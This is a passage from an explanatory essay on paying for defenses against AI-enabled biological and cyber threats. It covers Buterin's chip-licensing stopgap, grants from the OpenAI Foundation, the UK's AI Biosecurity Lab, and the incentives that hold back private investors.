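Four months is an average for general ability, and the lag for a particular skill could be shorter, or longer if, for example, a developer leaves virology papers out of an open model's training data. The largest open models also need expensive hardware. A well-funded group could use one immediately, but an individual might have to wait until a similar model runs on a home computer. Toner thinks an ability that first required a world-class computing cluster often takes only a couple of years to reach a home computer, and Buterin suggests about five years from supercomputer to laptop. Even five years is too short to rely on ordinary building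 renovation.

Buterin's *d/acc* essay describes a form of chip licensing, which he calls a temporary stopgap, that could add time in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. If one body refused, the world would lose 90 to 99 percent of its available computing power, ideally for one or two years. A signature would apply to every chip or to none, so a government couldn't exempt its own military. Two extra years would be long enough for every defense in the table except the ventilation. But the control would have to be built into the chips before the emergency.

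### Who pays in late 2026

The US government remains the main customer for medical countermeasures, despite the proposed cuts to its programs. The OpenAI Foundation may be the largest new source of money for other defenses. Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at 26 percent, worth an estimated $250 billion if investors value the company at about $1 trillion. That would make the foundation the world's richest charity.

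The OpenAI Foundation chose Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to lead its work on AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reports that the foundation is finalizing more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In biosecurity, he gives priority to defenses that work against any pathogen, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. Government budgets for drugs and vaccines tend to leave these measures out.

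The sums are still small compared with the foundation's wealth. It began making grants only in 2026 and aims to give away $1 billion in its current financial year. According to Entrevue, its largest grant by September was $100 million to improve access to hepatitis C treatment. *The Four Pillars* estimates that everything in its plan except medical countermeasures would cost less than $1 billion, so the foundation could pay for all of those measures.

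In October 2026 the United Kingdom announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes two aims for the lab: to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The first could produce countermeasures and the second is prevention, but neither involves putting filters in buildings.

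OpenAI's other large contributions are also mostly access to its products. In May it opened a biology model to approved biodefense developers and US government partners, a program that OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* calls defensive acceleration. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidized security tools, training and support for water utilities, power companies, local governments and community banks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. This is useful because such organizations can rarely afford the best tools. But OpenAI sets the price of what it gives away, so the contribution may cost it much less than $1 billion. Recipients also can't use credits to buy respirators or pay someone to install a patch.

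### Why investors hold back

Private investors have put some money into biodefense. Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News* reports that Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to design antibody drugs against dangerous pathogens, has raised $36 million, with OpenAI among its backers. In 2024 the startup program Entrepreneur First offered to invest $250,000 in each company that came out of a course on defensive technology. Yet *Pox Populi*, a podcast episode on biosecurity from The Frontier, lists investors' incentives among the obstacles to the field's progress.

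As with other spending on resilience, most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Suppose air cleaners for an office cost $5,000 a year, save the employer $3,000 in sick days and save everyone else $20,000 by slowing the spread of disease. The employer won't buy them, even though their total benefit is more than four times their cost. A subsidy of a little over $2,000 would make them worth buying for the employer.

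Demand is also unreliable. Many US companies began making masks in 2020 but closed or stopped production within about two years, when demand collapsed and cheap imports returned. An investor who remembers this will want a guaranteed buyer before building a factory. In a severe emergency, a government might also limit prices, which would take away the profits meant to make up for years of low demand.

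Anyone can copy some of the most useful defenses. Buterin wants vaccine designs and security tools to be open so that people can check them and make them locally, but a company that publishes its design gives up much of its income. He notes that the leading projects in most areas of d/acc are still proprietary. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the same problem with scientific data, some of which nobody collects or shares because no single institution has enough reason to pay for it.

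Buterin has helped design ways to fund such public goods. In quadratic funding, many people make small donations and a central fund adds to them. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × 1)², or $10,000, if the central fund has enough money, while a single donation of $100 brings it only $100. The formula favors projects with many donors, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest in which important work that few people see gets nothing. A laboratory that tests how well respirators fit would probably receive little.

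Buterin also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment legally liable if an AI system uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give a power company or a laboratory a reason to pay for security before an attack, without anyone having to predict which AI system would carry it out. Liability wouldn't deter militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster, and a small water utility might be unable to pay for either the protection or the damage.

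Cleaner air is useful every year, unlike most biodefenses. If filters and lamps clearly reduced colds and influenza, schools and employers would have a reason to buy them long before a pandemic, and manufacturers would have steady customers. The disappointing care-home trials are therefore a problem for funding as well as for medicine. Larger trials that covered bedrooms or whole buildings could show whether this market exists.
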